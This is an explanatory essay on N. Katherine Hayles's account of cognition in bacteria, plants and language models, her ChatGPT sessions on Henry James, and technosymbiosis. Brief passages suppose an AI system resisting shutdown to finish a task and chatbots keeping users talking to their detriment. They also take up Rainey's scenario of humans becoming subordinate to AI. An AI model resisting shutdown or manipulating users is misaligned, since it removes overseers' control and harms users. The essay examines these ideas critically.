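# N. Katherine Hayles on AI as a Nonhuman Symbiont

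## What Hayles counts as cognition, from a bacterium to ChatGPT

N. Katherine Hayles is an American literary scholar who writes about the relations between literature, science and technology. She trained in chemistry before moving to literary criticism and is now a research professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. In her best-known book, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she described how cybernetics and computing changed the idea of the human being. In *Unthought* (2017), she argued that conscious thought is only a small part of human cognition. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she extends that argument to bacteria, plants, animals and some forms of artificial intelligence (AI).

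Hayles says the main purpose of her 2025 book is to criticize the belief that humans are the dominant species because of their superior cognition. She links this form of anthropocentrism to the environmental crisis, because people who regard themselves as superior conclude that they are entitled to exploit the earth's resources whatever the damage. Her alternative treats other organisms and AI as "nonhuman symbionts", beings whose lives or workings are intertwined with those of humans, for better or worse. This alternative depends on a definition of cognition that both a bacterium and a chatbot could meet.

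### Cognition without consciousness

In *Unthought*, Hayles defined cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". This definition does not require awareness. *Modes of Cognition*, her essay on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), begins with evidence from humans. Consciousness registers what is happening about 500 milliseconds after a sensation begins. Implicit cognition, which controls learned movements such as riding a bicycle, acts within 200 milliseconds. This is why athletes practice a movement until they no longer have to think about it.

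Hayles places nonconscious cognition, which is fast and very good at recognizing patterns, beneath implicit cognition. In one experiment she cites, people looked at noisy images containing faint hidden patterns. They could not say what the patterns were, but their response times showed that they had learned to anticipate them.

Hayles distinguishes nonconscious cognition from Freud's unconscious. She told Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, that Freud's unconscious consists of material that consciousness has repressed, so it requires consciousness to come first. Nonconscious cognition evolved before consciousness and communicates continuously with it. If consciousness evolved later, an organism can have nonconscious cognition without it, and on her account most organisms on earth do.

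What an organism can interpret depends on its umwelt, the German biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world that a species constructs through its senses and abilities. Many insects see ultraviolet light, and bogong moths navigate by magnetic fields. Humans can study such worlds but cannot live in them. Hayles relates all these kinds of cognition through her integrated cognitive framework, or ICF. It describes each kind according to the umwelt from which it arises, and since no species sees reality objectively, it places none at the top. The framework also includes machines. In *Bacteria to AI*, a review of the book, Larsen (2026) quotes Hayles as asking "what the computer's umwelt is".

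### Five criteria

To exclude thermostats from this broad definition, Hayles requires a living organism's behavior to meet all five of her criteria: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning, which she abbreviates as SIRAL.

Sensing means only receiving information from the environment. Interpreting means selecting among options when processing that information. Her example is a 1959 study of the frog's eye, which found that the eye organizes and interprets visual information before sending it to the brain. An organism that selects can make mistakes, unlike a rock rolling downhill, which has no options to select among.

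The requirement of flexible response excludes homeostatic devices, which run on automatic feedback, and fixed biological adaptations. Hayles warns that a behavior may look fixed only because nobody has tested it. Tree frog eggs seemed to hatch automatically until the biologist Karen Warkentin bumped into a clutch in Costa Rica and saw several embryos hatch at once. She and her colleagues then housed eggs with snakes that eat them, and she watched embryos burst out of eggs already in a snake's mouth.

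Anticipation is preparation for something that has not happened yet. The Cornish mallow turns its leaves at night toward where the sun will rise, and keeps doing so for a few days without sunlight. For Hayles, a tree that drops its leaves in the cold also gives a sign of the coming winter. This example is hard to reconcile with the criterion of flexibility, since leaf fall could well be the sort of automatic adaptation she wants to exclude.

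Learning, the last criterion, means that past experience changes what the organism does. Monica Gagliano and her team found habituation, the simplest form of learning, in sensitive plants, which fold their leaves when disturbed. After repeated harmless drops, the plants stopped folding their leaves, and some still didn't fold them when dropped after a month undisturbed.

The evidence for anything more advanced in plants is weak. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes with a fan and a light at the top. After three days of training, the fan alone influenced which arm the seedlings grew into, much as a bell alone made Pavlov's dogs salivate. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample and did not find the effect. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy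 and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, called Markel's protocol unsuitable for testing the claim. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, argued that differences between the two set-ups could not explain the failure. Hayles mentions the failed replication and the objection in a note but omits Markel's answer. Until someone else replicates the effect, her case for learning in plants must rest on simpler behavior such as habituation.

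Hayles's general approach has support from a stricter writer, Rosciglione (2026). *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* also attributes cognition without consciousness to plants. Its thresholds resemble SIRAL, requiring a plant to integrate several signals, select among alternative responses and use information from beyond the immediate stimulus. However, Rosciglione holds that a lasting change in a plant's physiology is not enough to establish learning, and she urges caution about attributing animal-like associative learning to plants.

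### The bacterium and the brainless frog

The bacterial case comes from Yitzhak Pilpel's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. In Hayles's telling, the researchers gave *E. coli* two sugars, lactose and then maltose. After several generations, the bacteria began to activate their maltose genes as soon as they detected lactose, as if they expected maltose to follow. With the order reversed, maltose did not activate the lactose genes. When the researchers stopped supplying maltose after lactose, the response disappeared over several generations. Hayles compares this to Pavlov's dogs unlearning their response to the bell.

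However, according to the review *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*, the response evolved not in the laboratory but in the gut, where *E. coli* meets lactose first and maltose about three hours later. In the laboratory, bacteria that grew on constant lactose lost the response. Researchers can produce a new anticipatory response in the laboratory, but "several generations" understates the effort. In *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022) alternated the sugar rhamnose with the herbicide paraquat for about 850 generations.

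Bacteria don't pick up every regularity in their surroundings either. Galactose also comes before maltose in the gut, yet Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, found that galactose turns the maltose genes down. They bred mutants that responded to galactose by preparing for maltose, but these were 12% to 20% less fit than the ordinary strain, so exploiting this regularity did more harm than good.

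No individual bacterium learns anything in these experiments; the change happens in the genes of a population. Hayles accepts that the response still counts as an adaptation and not as fully cognitive behavior, but she takes it as a sign that the line between adaptation and learning is less clear than biologists had thought. By contrast, Deans (2021), in *Biological Prescience*, reviews anticipatory gene networks in bacteria and yeast as evidence that "non-cognitive organisms" can anticipate. If Deans is right, anticipation is older and more widespread than cognition, and finding it in a microbe does not make the microbe cognitive.

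Hayles's better bacterial example is chemotaxis, the movement of a single bacterium along a chemical gradient toward food or away from a toxin. She relies on the biologists Chris Fields and Michael Levin, who argue that the bacterium needs an internal frame of reference to tell more from less. Maintaining that frame takes energy, so the bacterium detects only differences it can act on, and Fields and Levin consider a difference that calls for action meaningful. This supports sensing and interpretation in an individual cell. However, Hayles does not apply all five criteria to chemotaxis, and learning is the one that most needs an argument.

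Hayles uses frogs without brains as her negative example. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed the brains of a series of frogs and put paper soaked in acetic acid on their bellies. A frog would raise a leg to wipe the acid away, and when Pflüger cut off that leg, it made the same motion with the other. Hayles grants that the frogs sensed, interpreted and responded, but she doesn't count this as cognition because she considers the response automatic, with no anticipation or learning. She does not conclude that cognition requires a brain. Frogs evolved to do their cognitive work with neurons and lose that ability when the brain is removed, while plants never depended on neurons.

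The verdict on the frogs seems right, but the flexibility criterion doesn't establish it. Using a second leg when the first is missing is at least another option, and Hayles doesn't say how many options make a response flexible. Learning better distinguishes the frogs from the cases she counts as cognition, so it is important to ask who or what learns in the case of ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT and the figure in the carpet

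A language model has no sense organs and no contact with the server farm that runs it, so Hayles changes what "environment" means. She says the model senses a conceptual environment, or conceptual umwelt, made up of the representations it has built from the billions of human-written texts in its training data. With that change, she finds that ChatGPT meets what she calls the "(modified) SIRAL criteria". It interprets through networks of correlations, in which "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". Its answers vary with context, and even when a user repeats the same prompt. It anticipates, most strikingly when it predicts how people will react in a given situation. And it must have learned, since otherwise it could not use language as it does.

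A model can answer the same prompt differently because it draws at random among likely words, which is poor evidence of flexibility. The way its answers change with the context is much better evidence. The case for learning is harder to make. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed once training ends, and Hayles herself notes that a trained model retains only the text of the current session and loses it when the session is over. The model learns mostly in one period and responds in another, which looks a little like her bacteria, whose genes change over generations and then govern what each cell does. She calls the bacterial change adaptation and the model's change learning. One could defend the distinction on the grounds that training alters a single system and not a breeding population, but she does not make that argument.

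Hayles then tested the chatbot in her own field, literary criticism, holding several sessions with ChatGPT 3.5 in October 2024 about *The Figure in the Carpet*, an 1896 novella by Henry James. A young critic learns from the novelist Hugh Vereker that a single hidden idea runs through all of Vereker's work, like a complex figure in a Persian carpet. A rival critic, George Corvick, announces that he has found it, but dies before he can publish. His widow refuses to reveal it, and after her death it turns out that her second husband never knew. The reader never finds out either, and critics have never agreed on what the story means.

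She chose it partly for that reason and partly for an analogy, in which selfhood might be a model's figure in the carpet. Nearly every text humans write bears traces of what it is to be a self, and a model can detect this pattern throughout its data without, in her view, having a self in the human sense.

The results were mixed. In one session ChatGPT gave the novelist's name to the narrator, a young critic, and said that the novelist was unnamed. Hayles suspects that critics' habit of calling the narrator "unnamed" confused it. She also asked why Corvick succeeds where the narrator fails, a question she doubted published criticism would answer. ChatGPT credited Corvick with "a fresh perspective and an open mind", but she found little support for this in the text. When asked why James never reveals the secret, it gave a standard view that is easy to find on the web. When asked whether James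 might have meant the secret as a joke, it agreed that the story could be "playful commentary" on literary criticism and listed three ways to read it that way.

ChatGPT's answer about the human sense of self impressed her most. It pointed to the narrator's search for an identity through the secret, his faulty assumptions about what others know, and his dependence on their opinion of him. She would have given a student an A for it. She also asked ChatGPT whether its own texts had hidden meanings. It replied that it did not intend any, but that language allows layers of meaning that readers may find.

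Hayles concluded that such answers are very far from a string of likely next words. She argues that a system using only next-word probability could not construct an argument or write working computer code. The sessions are weak evidence. She asked the questions and marked the answers herself, with no human answers for comparison, and the model could have drawn on the plentiful criticism of the story online. The question best designed to prevent the model from relying on that criticism received one of the weaker replies. Still, she is right that "predicting the next word" describes a model's task without specifying what has to happen inside the model to do it well, a point her opponents tend to overlook.

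### Whether the words mean anything

Her opponents here are Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) that a model's text has no meaning except what readers project onto it. Hayles presents their objection as the claim that words get their meaning from contact with things, so a system that has never seen, touched or sat under a tree does not know what "tree" means.

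She had already conceded part of this. In the essay *Inside the Mind of an AI*, which shares its title with a chapter of the book, Hayles (2022) compared the language model GPT-3 with a small child. The child learns "cup" along with the cup's movement to the mouth, the caregiver who holds it and the feelings of the moment. GPT-3 connects "tree" with words such as "bark", "leaves" and "roots", but not with trees as objects in the world. She calls the result a systemic fragility of reference, and expected it to appear within a couple of paragraphs. In one exchange that circulated online, GPT-3 denied that it was conscious or could feel anything, then said it was replying only to defend its honor.

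Hayles answers the objection by saying that contact with things is only one source of meaning. In The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), a podcast interview, she said that most meanings connect words with other words. "Democracy" refers to an idea about social organization, which nobody can point to as they would to a tree. She agreed that a model lacks firsthand knowledge. As an example, she said that a kindergartner could measure the height of a stack of three pennies, a dime and a nickel, but an AI could not work it out. This is a poor example, because the thickness of each coin is published and finding the height only requires adding them up.

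The reply shows that a speaker can use some words without contact with what they refer to, but not that a speaker could do without such contact altogether. A dictionary is useful to someone who already knows some of its words by other means, and people who talk about democracy have usually had some related experience, such as standing in a line or losing a vote. The best answer available to Hayles is that the model has indirect contact with the world through the people who wrote its training texts. They had bodies and lived among trees, and the patterns in their writing preserve much of what they found there. That would make the model's meanings secondhand and sometimes unreliable, which is close to the middle position of her 2022 essay.

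John Cayley, who makes computer-generated literature and teaches at Brown University, rejects even this much. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents*, Cayley (2026) argues that digital text is not language. The machine contains only formal representations, governed by the logic of computation. They look like words once a screen displays them, and they become language only when someone reads them. A large language model works with tokens rather than words, and these are character sequences often shorter than a word. So nothing the model does with a prompt is "connected to meaning", in the terms of Hayles's definition, until a human reads the output. Cayley also doubts that an inert process with no definite body could have an umwelt.

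Cayley also objects to Hayles's term "cognitive assemblage", a group of people, other organisms and machines through which information, interpretations and meanings circulate. He prefers "codependency", because in his view meaning does not flow back and forth between writer and program. He illustrates this with a short program he wrote that prints 256 words drawn at random from its own code. The output gave him new thoughts about the philosopher Henri Bergson, but he did the thinking himself.

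The illustration is convincing for a program of that size, whose author knows exactly what it does. It applies less easily to large language models, which Cayley admits humans cannot currently interpret. His argument from the formal nature of computing may also rule out meaning in brains. A neuron either fires or does not, as Hayles points out, and a single firing has no more meaning than a single bit. If meaning can arise from neurons firing, Cayley needs a further argument to show that it cannot arise from bits. He argues that people live in bodies, are vulnerable and address one another at moments that do not return, while a trained model is a snapshot. Hayles agrees that the model lacks a body, but she and Cayley differ on whether meaning requires one, and a model's good answers about Henry James would not settle that disagreement.

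AI models have changed since Hayles wrote the book, which has a chapter on GPT-3 followed by one with GPT-4 in its title. Catherine Bowden, in a review for the British Society for Literature and Science titled *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, found the pages on GPT-3's literary abilities "slightly dated". Hayles told Damiani in April 2025 that parts of the book were "already obsolete", and mentioned the discovery that many models rely on rules of thumb rather than on reasoning as such. By December 2026 the leading models work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

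This helps her case on some criteria more than on others. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes its next step is responding to feedback from its environment, which fits "sensing" better than a store of training texts does. Whether the agent also learns, in the sense that the frogs did not, depends on what it retains after the task.

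## Gut bacteria, computer networks and the idea of technosymbiosis

Hayles borrows her term for the relation between humans and AI from biology, where symbiosis means two species living in close association. The botanist Anton de Bary defined it in 1879 as the living together of "dissimilarly named organisms", according to *Integrated Symbiotic Pleiotropy*, and biologists have since extended the term to cover genomes and even molecules. In everyday use, it suggests that both species gain. Hayles's usual example is the cattle egret, which perches on a cow and eats the bugs it finds there, helping both animals. As a technical term, symbiosis also covers parasitism, in which one species benefits at the other's expense.

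In Love & Philosophy's *Rethinking Cognition*, a 2025 podcast interview, Hayles described symbiosis as a spectrum. The egret and the cow merely live near each other, while gut bacteria are so much a part of human biology that, she said, people could not live without them. She told Damiani that the human body contains about ten times as many nonhuman cells as human ones, but that figure is out of date. Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo revised the ratio to roughly one to one in 2016. The correction doesn't affect her point, which depends on what the bacteria do in the body rather than how many there are.

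Some symbionts live inside another organism's cells. The American biologist Lynn Margulis argued that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from free-living bacteria that another cell absorbed without fully digesting. The two eventually merged, which helped produce the eukaryotic cell, the kind with a nucleus that makes up all plants and animals. Biologists now accept that this merger happened, and Hayles cites as evidence the fact that mitochondria still have their own DNA, separate from that in the nucleus.

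Hayles also credits Margulis with the larger claim that symbiosis, not natural selection, was the primary driver of evolution. She repeats it without objecting, but evolutionary biologists generally do not accept it. The merger involves both processes. Merging can produce a new kind of cell, but that cell becomes common only if its descendants outreproduce their competitors, which is natural selection. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) treats the merger as one of several major transitions within Darwinian evolution, along with the origin of chromosomes and of multicellular bodies. Hayles's argument doesn't depend on the larger claim. She told The Good Robot that Darwin was right that individuals strive to survive and reproduce, and that the evidence for evolution is massive.

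### From biotechnoevolution to technosymbiosis

Before Hayles used the word "technosymbiosis", she called the idea "biotechnoevolution" in *Can Computers Create Meanings?* (Hayles, 2019). Neurons limit how fast humans can think and how much they can remember, so humans invented computational media, her term for computers and the networks that connect them, to extend their abilities. She argued that the two have evolved together since then. She was answering the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who holds that computers are not cognitive. She granted that computers are clearly not autonomous, but argued that they evolve through their partnership with humans. She called the assumption that only an autonomous being can be cognitive "biologism", because it applies a rule from biology to machines without justification.

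In *Technosymbiosis*, the opening chapter of the collection *Feminist AI*, Hayles (2023) offered the title's new word as a better metaphor for the relation between AI and its environment. She wanted a term that connected the growing power of computers with the environmental crisis and challenged the belief that only humans make meaning. Johnson (2025), in *Feminist AI*, a review of the collection, reports that Hayles also urged feminists to ally with the people, often men, who already work on AI, so that they could influence the goals and assumptions of systems such as predictive algorithms.

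By the 2025 book, "technosymbiosis" had replaced the older term. Hayles reused the main title of her 2019 essay for the second chapter but changed the subtitle from "A Cyber/Bio/Semiotic Perspective" to "A Technosymbiotic Perspective". She told The Good Robot that technosymbiosis is a symbiotic relationship between humans, nonhumans and technical devices such as AI. The word has mostly positive connotations for her, but as with symbiosis in biology, the relationship can be harmful.

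People depended on tools long before computers. A sharpened stone let them make an axe, and an axe let them hollow out a canoe. In *The end of being human*, Hayles says the bond with computers is so strong because they are the first technologies with cognitive abilities. Her explanation depends on how she defines cognition. If Cayley is right that a language model interprets nothing until a human reads its output, people may depend on it heavily, but only as they depend on other tools.

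### If every computer stopped

In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, Hayles (2019) shows how much people depend on computational media by imagining that something "fried" all of them tomorrow. Cars, trucks, planes, railroads and subways would stop at once, cutting off supply lines. The electrical grid and water purification plants, which people and computers run together, would begin to fail soon if not immediately. People would lose the web, cell phones, radio and television. Markets would crash and the global economy would fall into chaos. Hayles thinks perhaps most people now alive would die.

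Hayles concludes that humans and computers have already become symbionts. Each partner in a symbiosis gains something from the other but also becomes vulnerable to whatever happens to the other.

Hayles doesn't calculate the death toll, which would depend on how much food and fuel people had stored and how quickly they could get pumps and power stations working by hand. It would also vary by place. When she returned to the subject on Love & Philosophy, she spoke of developed societies and said work would come to a halt in a country like the United States. A family that grows its own food and draws water from a well would last longer than one on the twentieth floor of an apartment building.

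The experiment establishes dependence, but dependence is not enough for symbiosis with a cognitive partner. Removing electricity instead of computers would have much the same outcome, though nobody thinks electricity interprets anything. Hayles's answer, in the same essay, is that energy and materials flow through a cognitive assemblage, but the people and machines she calls "cognizers" make the selections that direct them. A computer that balances a power grid, for example, selects where to send the current.

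A harder problem for her is that the experiment concerns computing in general, and she published it three years before ChatGPT. If every language model stopped tomorrow while other computers kept working, many people would lose a tool they use every day, but the systems on her list could keep running wherever they did not rely on such models. In 2025 she said that computational media were already essential to infrastructure, for which there is good evidence, but she was making a forecast when she said that AI was going to become essential to human cognition.

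Dependence also creates openings for attack. Hayles lists hacking, cyberwarfare, computer viruses and other malware, and says that AI brings enormous risks of its own, though she does not want risk to dominate the discussion. She doesn't remark that in each of the harms she names, people use computers to hurt other people. None is a case of a computer living at a human's expense, as a tapeworm does. Her examples show that a symbiosis can be dangerous without being parasitic, because a third party can exploit it.

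### Opposite directions

Hayles expects both partners to change. On the *unSILOed* podcast, she said that humans and computers have evolved in opposite directions. Humans began immersed in their environment, since they could not have survived otherwise, and later developed abstraction. Computers began with abstraction and are now moving toward immersion as engineers connect them to networks, sensors, and actuators that let them move things. Humans also began with a purpose, survival, and went on to design, while computers began as designed objects and, with AI, "seem to be evolving toward purpose", by which she means survival.

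The part about immersion fairly describes what engineers have done. Programs once received numbers on punched cards, and some now steer vehicles. The part about purpose is less secure, and her terms have shifted. In the 2019 essay on meaning, she wrote that when humans build computers, "design and purpose" take the place of the biological imperatives of survival and reproduction, a change she called the First Great Inversion. On the podcast, she instead treats survival as the purpose.

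The word "evolve" also covers two different processes. Natural selection made survival matter to organisms, because those that didn't pursue it left fewer descendants. Computers change because people redesign and retrain them. An AI system might still resist being switched off, for instance to finish its task, but survival would then be a means to something else. To show that computers are acquiring the same purpose as organisms, Hayles would need evidence that a system tries to preserve itself when no task requires it.

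Hayles uses gene editing as her example of biology and technology already working together. She told Damiani that quantum phenomena, biological evolution and the development of humans alongside their tools were once separate domains but have now begun to interact. In gene editing, she said, the cognitive abilities of bacteria combine with technology to change humans and other species. The best-known method, CRISPR, adapts a defense that bacteria use against viruses. A bacterium that survives an infection can keep a piece of the virus's DNA and use it to recognize and cut the same DNA if the virus returns. Researchers use the cutting enzyme with their own guide, which they usually choose with software that searches a genome for a suitable place to cut.

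So bacteria, people and computers all contribute, but in different ways. When a researcher uses the enzyme on a human cell, no bacterium is sensing or interpreting anything. Bacteria supplied the enzyme, but people, and perhaps their software, do the selecting. The defense is more useful to Hayles as it works in bacteria, where a single cell changes its later behavior because of a past infection. That is closer to learning than what happened in the sugar experiments with *E. coli*, where only the population changed.

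### Anna Karenina's bacteria

Biologists call a host together with its microbes a holobiont, and Hayles accepts that humans are holobionts. One might therefore doubt that a human is an individual at all. Hayles also draws on Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, who replaced "autopoiesis", the idea that living systems make themselves, with "sympoiesis", or making together. But Hayles objects to carrying these ideas so far that no boundary remains between an organism and its environment.

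Her counterexample is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, whose symbionts all die with her when she throws herself in front of a train. Hayles argues that the decision is so bad for them that Anna must have made it as an individual. A parasite might drive its host to self-destruction if the parasite benefited, but nothing living in Anna's body benefits from her death, which supports Hayles's argument. However, Anna's decision conflicts with Hayles's claim to The Good Robot that the decisions organisms make are "universally in favor of continuing their existence".

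Hayles also keeps the concept of the individual because evolutionary theory needs organisms that strive to survive and reproduce, and systems theory needs a system that differs from its environment. In systems theory, she prefers the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists who introduced autopoiesis. On her reading, Maturana and Varela held that no information enters an organism from outside, while Luhmann held that information enters a system but is processed only in the system's own terms. A doctor, for example, listens to a patient's complaint and sorts it into medical categories such as anemia or heart disease. Such a boundary lets a person take in a great deal from gut bacteria or a chatbot and remain a distinct individual.

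Hayles takes a middle position: people sometimes act as individuals and sometimes as holobionts. The concept of the individual is as necessary in technosymbiosis as it is in biology, because nobody can say whether a relationship is mutually beneficial or parasitic without telling the partners apart and asking how each of them fares.

### Partner, host or parasite

Computers need people to make their chips, supply their power and replace the parts that fail. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* defines interdependence as a division of essential functions, and notes that units with an obligate dependence typically can no longer exist without their partners. Computers fit that description, but humans as a species do not, since they lived without computers for nearly all of their history. People do need computers to live as they do now, and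 today's cities could not exist without them.

Hayles sees signs that people's relationship with computers is becoming more than dependence. In *The end of being human*, she cites the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who found that in the major transitions of evolution some entities stop replicating independently and reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. She admits that people can still have children without computers, but says societies can no longer replicate themselves at scale without computational infrastructure. Her example is terraforming, or making another planet habitable, which is a strange choice because no society has ever done it. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* also makes clear a gap in her reasoning, which is that people may become unable to live apart from their society even if the society itself does not become something that reproduces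 in the Darwinian sense.

The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) nevertheless ask, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, whether deepening interdependence could merge humans and AI into a single unit of evolution. For that to happen, Rainey writes in his 2026 article, combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as combinations. Current language models do not reproduce. They persist while their makers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate without offspring.

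Heredity might not be hard to add, however. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that parents' AI devices could pass their algorithms to their children's devices. Children would then inherit any advantage or handicap the AI gave their family, along with their parents' genes. In his later article, a company that stored its routines and accumulated knowledge in an AI system could copy the system to a new site and recruit new people to work with it. Competition would favor the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves most reliably, and the company would tend to keep employees who complied with the system.

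This work makes Hayles's biological comparison more precise, but also less reassuring. In the merger she takes from Margulis, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genome. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. His coauthor Michael Hochberg says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because in many transitions the parts lost their autonomy but more complex and stable forms of organization resulted. That is true of cells, but people, unlike cells, might mind losing their autonomy.

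Mutualism is hard to distinguish from parasitism in present-day AI. Biologists ask how an association affects each partner's survival and reproduction. A chatbot may harm its users, but it does not reproduce, so it has no obvious gain to weigh against their loss. The clearest gains go to the company that owns it. If a chatbot keeps people talking to their own detriment, the relationship that most resembles parasitism is between the company and its customers. Hayles could reply that looking for reproduction in a machine is biologism again, but she would then need another account of how a computer could benefit, which her definition of technosymbiosis does not include.

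Even a beneficial association may not stay beneficial, because partners' interests can diverge. Rainey writes that if AI systems began to reproduce and evolve, keeping their interests aligned with those of humans would require policing, sanctions or partner choice, as in biological symbioses. Soybean plants, for example, house bacteria in root nodules in exchange for nitrogen, and sanction nodules that provide none by cutting their oxygen supply.

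Hayles names no mechanism of this kind in her essays and interviews on technosymbiosis. She hopes for accurate information, a wider circle of care and stronger planetary governance. She came closest in 2023, when she advised forming alliances with the people who build AI, since they can change what a system is designed to do. Rainey and Hochberg are not much more specific. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they recommend studying past transitions so that humans can steer this one toward cooperation and keep their agency.

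Human societies have rough equivalents of these mechanisms. Customers can switch to another company's model, and governments can fine a developer or ban a product. But a sanction works only if whoever imposes it can withstand the consequences. A soybean plant can starve one nodule because it has others. Hayles's thought experiment shows that no society could discipline its computers by switching them all off. The threat is still credible with AI, as long as people can replace one system with another or manage for a while without any.

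## A forest full of sensors and an ethics beyond humans

Hayles takes a case from Smart Forests, a research project that the sociologist Jennifer Gabrys leads at the University of Cambridge. The case concerns the satellites, ground sensors, laser scanners and robots that people now use to monitor forests. According to *Forests that Compute*, the Norwegian arts center BEK's notice of a talk by Gabrys, people often program these technologies to make forests more useful in the climate crisis, for example by helping them store more carbon.

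One can see a forest full of sensors as an object inside a digital system, supplying data for software to process and managers to act on. Its trees were sensing and responding to their surroundings long before anyone installed a sensor, so one can also see the devices as additions to a forest that itself computes.

Managers who see the forest as an object will ask which measurements to collect and what to optimize. If they optimize for carbon uptake, a plantation of one fast-growing species may look better than an old forest with hundreds. People who see the devices as parts of the forest will ask what the devices do for everything else in it, including the people who live there. Westerlaken, Gabrys and colleagues (2023) give the example of Indigenous territories where Amerindian ideas about which beings count as subjects change how digital technologies identify and monitor the forest.

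In her book, Hayles calls this kind of switch "reversible internality". BSLS describes her applying it to gene editing, where human scientists look like the only heroes until one considers what the bacteria contribute. She regards neither view as neutral, for a reason she takes from Luhmann in *My First Book and Where It Led* (2025): anyone who draws a line between a system and its environment also creates a blind spot, made up of all the other ways to draw it.

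Some descriptions are still better than others. Hayles holds a position she named "constrained constructivism" in 1991. In her view, nobody can say that a model of the world is correct, because nobody can step outside human experience to check. But people can reject a model by showing that it conflicts with experience. A model that predicts growth in a stand of dying trees fails this test, whoever built it. Both descriptions of the forest can pass, so people have to choose between them by deciding what matters.

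The idea of a forest that computes needs some care, because Hayles attributes cognition to organisms, and a forest is many organisms that compete as well as cooperate. But her account doesn't require a forest to have a single mind. She told Love & Philosophy that planetary cognition consists of individual cognitions interacting, like a symphony, and a forest could work the same way on a smaller scale.

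### From human superiority to wider care

Hayles's ethical argument starts from her claim that anthropocentrism drives environmental damage. She distinguishes it from anthropomorphism, or seeing other things in human terms, which she considers inevitable because people think with human brains. But people can give up the belief in their own superiority. In Electronic Book Review's *Interview with N. Katherine Hayles and Deena Larsen* (2026), she called it "incredibly arrogant" to think that human cognition is the only kind that counts.

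Hayles then argues that other organisms also make meaning. When a porcupine raises its quills as a warning, the gesture means something to both the porcupine and the predator. For Hayles, the most basic meaning for every organism is survival, so even a microbe makes meaning, though of a minimal kind.

She concludes that people should widen their circle of care. On Love & Philosophy, she said that prehistoric humans cared for their families and at most their tribe, and did not count the people in the next valley as human. Later societies extended care to the nation and, with the United Nations, began to look beyond it. She wants people to extend it further, to other species and the planet. She warned that if people give in to nationalism, which narrows that care, and continue to degrade the environment, humanity may have only about a hundred years left.

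The claim about causes is the weakest part of this argument. A logger may cut down a tree because he needs the wages, whatever he thinks of its cognition. And people who believe humans are superior may conclude that they have a duty to look after other species. Hayles comes close to this view herself. Larsen quotes the book as describing humans as "guardians" responsible for the welfare of "all cognitive beings, biological as well as technical". Two years earlier, in *Subversion of the Human Aura* (2023), Hayles had listed the right to claim stewardship over other species among the human pretensions that recent novels question. The two positions conflict less if guardianship is a duty rather than a right, but a guardian still makes decisions for others.

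Her history is also too simple, because the Amerindian cosmologies in the forest research show that people can treat nonhuman beings as subjects without first extending their care to a nation.

A larger gap is that an organism's ability to make meaning does not by itself show that it deserves care. Hayles often argues that people should care about other organisms because humans cannot survive without them. This practical argument covers gut bacteria and pollinating insects, but not a rare beetle that nobody would miss, and it gives people no reason to care about an organism for its own sake.

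Philosophers disagree about what gives something moral standing. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things before it has any interests to consider. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every living organism has a good of its own, whether or not it feels anything. A plant can flourish or wither, so on Taylor's view people can wrong it. He did not extend this to machines, because their purposes come from the people who make them.

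Singer's position excludes plants and probably today's AI, while Taylor's includes the plants but not the AI, so neither gives Hayles everything she wants. She instead sets two levels of concern. In *Subversion of the Human Aura*, she asks for "respect for cognition wherever it occurs", including in plants and computational media. She would extend the human aura, her term for the sense that each person is unique and irreplaceable, to animals and to conscious robots if they ever exist. She also endorses equal rights for sentient robots.

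So cognition earns respect in her scheme, but the case for equal rights rests on sentience. This division is sensible, because if cognition were enough for equal rights, taking antibiotics would be a grave wrong, since they kill vast numbers of bacteria. But she doesn't say what respect requires. At a minimum, it could mean that nobody should destroy a cognitive being without a good reason. A person with pneumonia would have a good reason to take antibiotics, but someone clearing old trees would have to justify it by more than the carbon figures.

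### What Hayles keeps of liberal humanism

Hayles develops her ethics partly in opposition to liberal humanism, the Enlightenment philosophy of the free and rational individual. Her alternative, which she calls ecological relationality, is to understand humans through their relations within a planetary ecology. She contrasts it with "political liberalism" in the title of her book's last chapter, but she doesn't reject liberal humanism outright.

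Hayles told Damiani that liberal humanism brought real improvements, since a person who worked for wages was better off than a serf. John Locke based it on self-ownership, the idea that people own their bodies and therefore their labor, which they can use to improve their lives. Yet this philosophy existed alongside slavery and indentured servitude. Hayles cites the American scholar Lisa Lowe, who argues that some people's gains depended on other people's servitude. The leisure of middle-class English families, for example, depended on plantation workers who had none.

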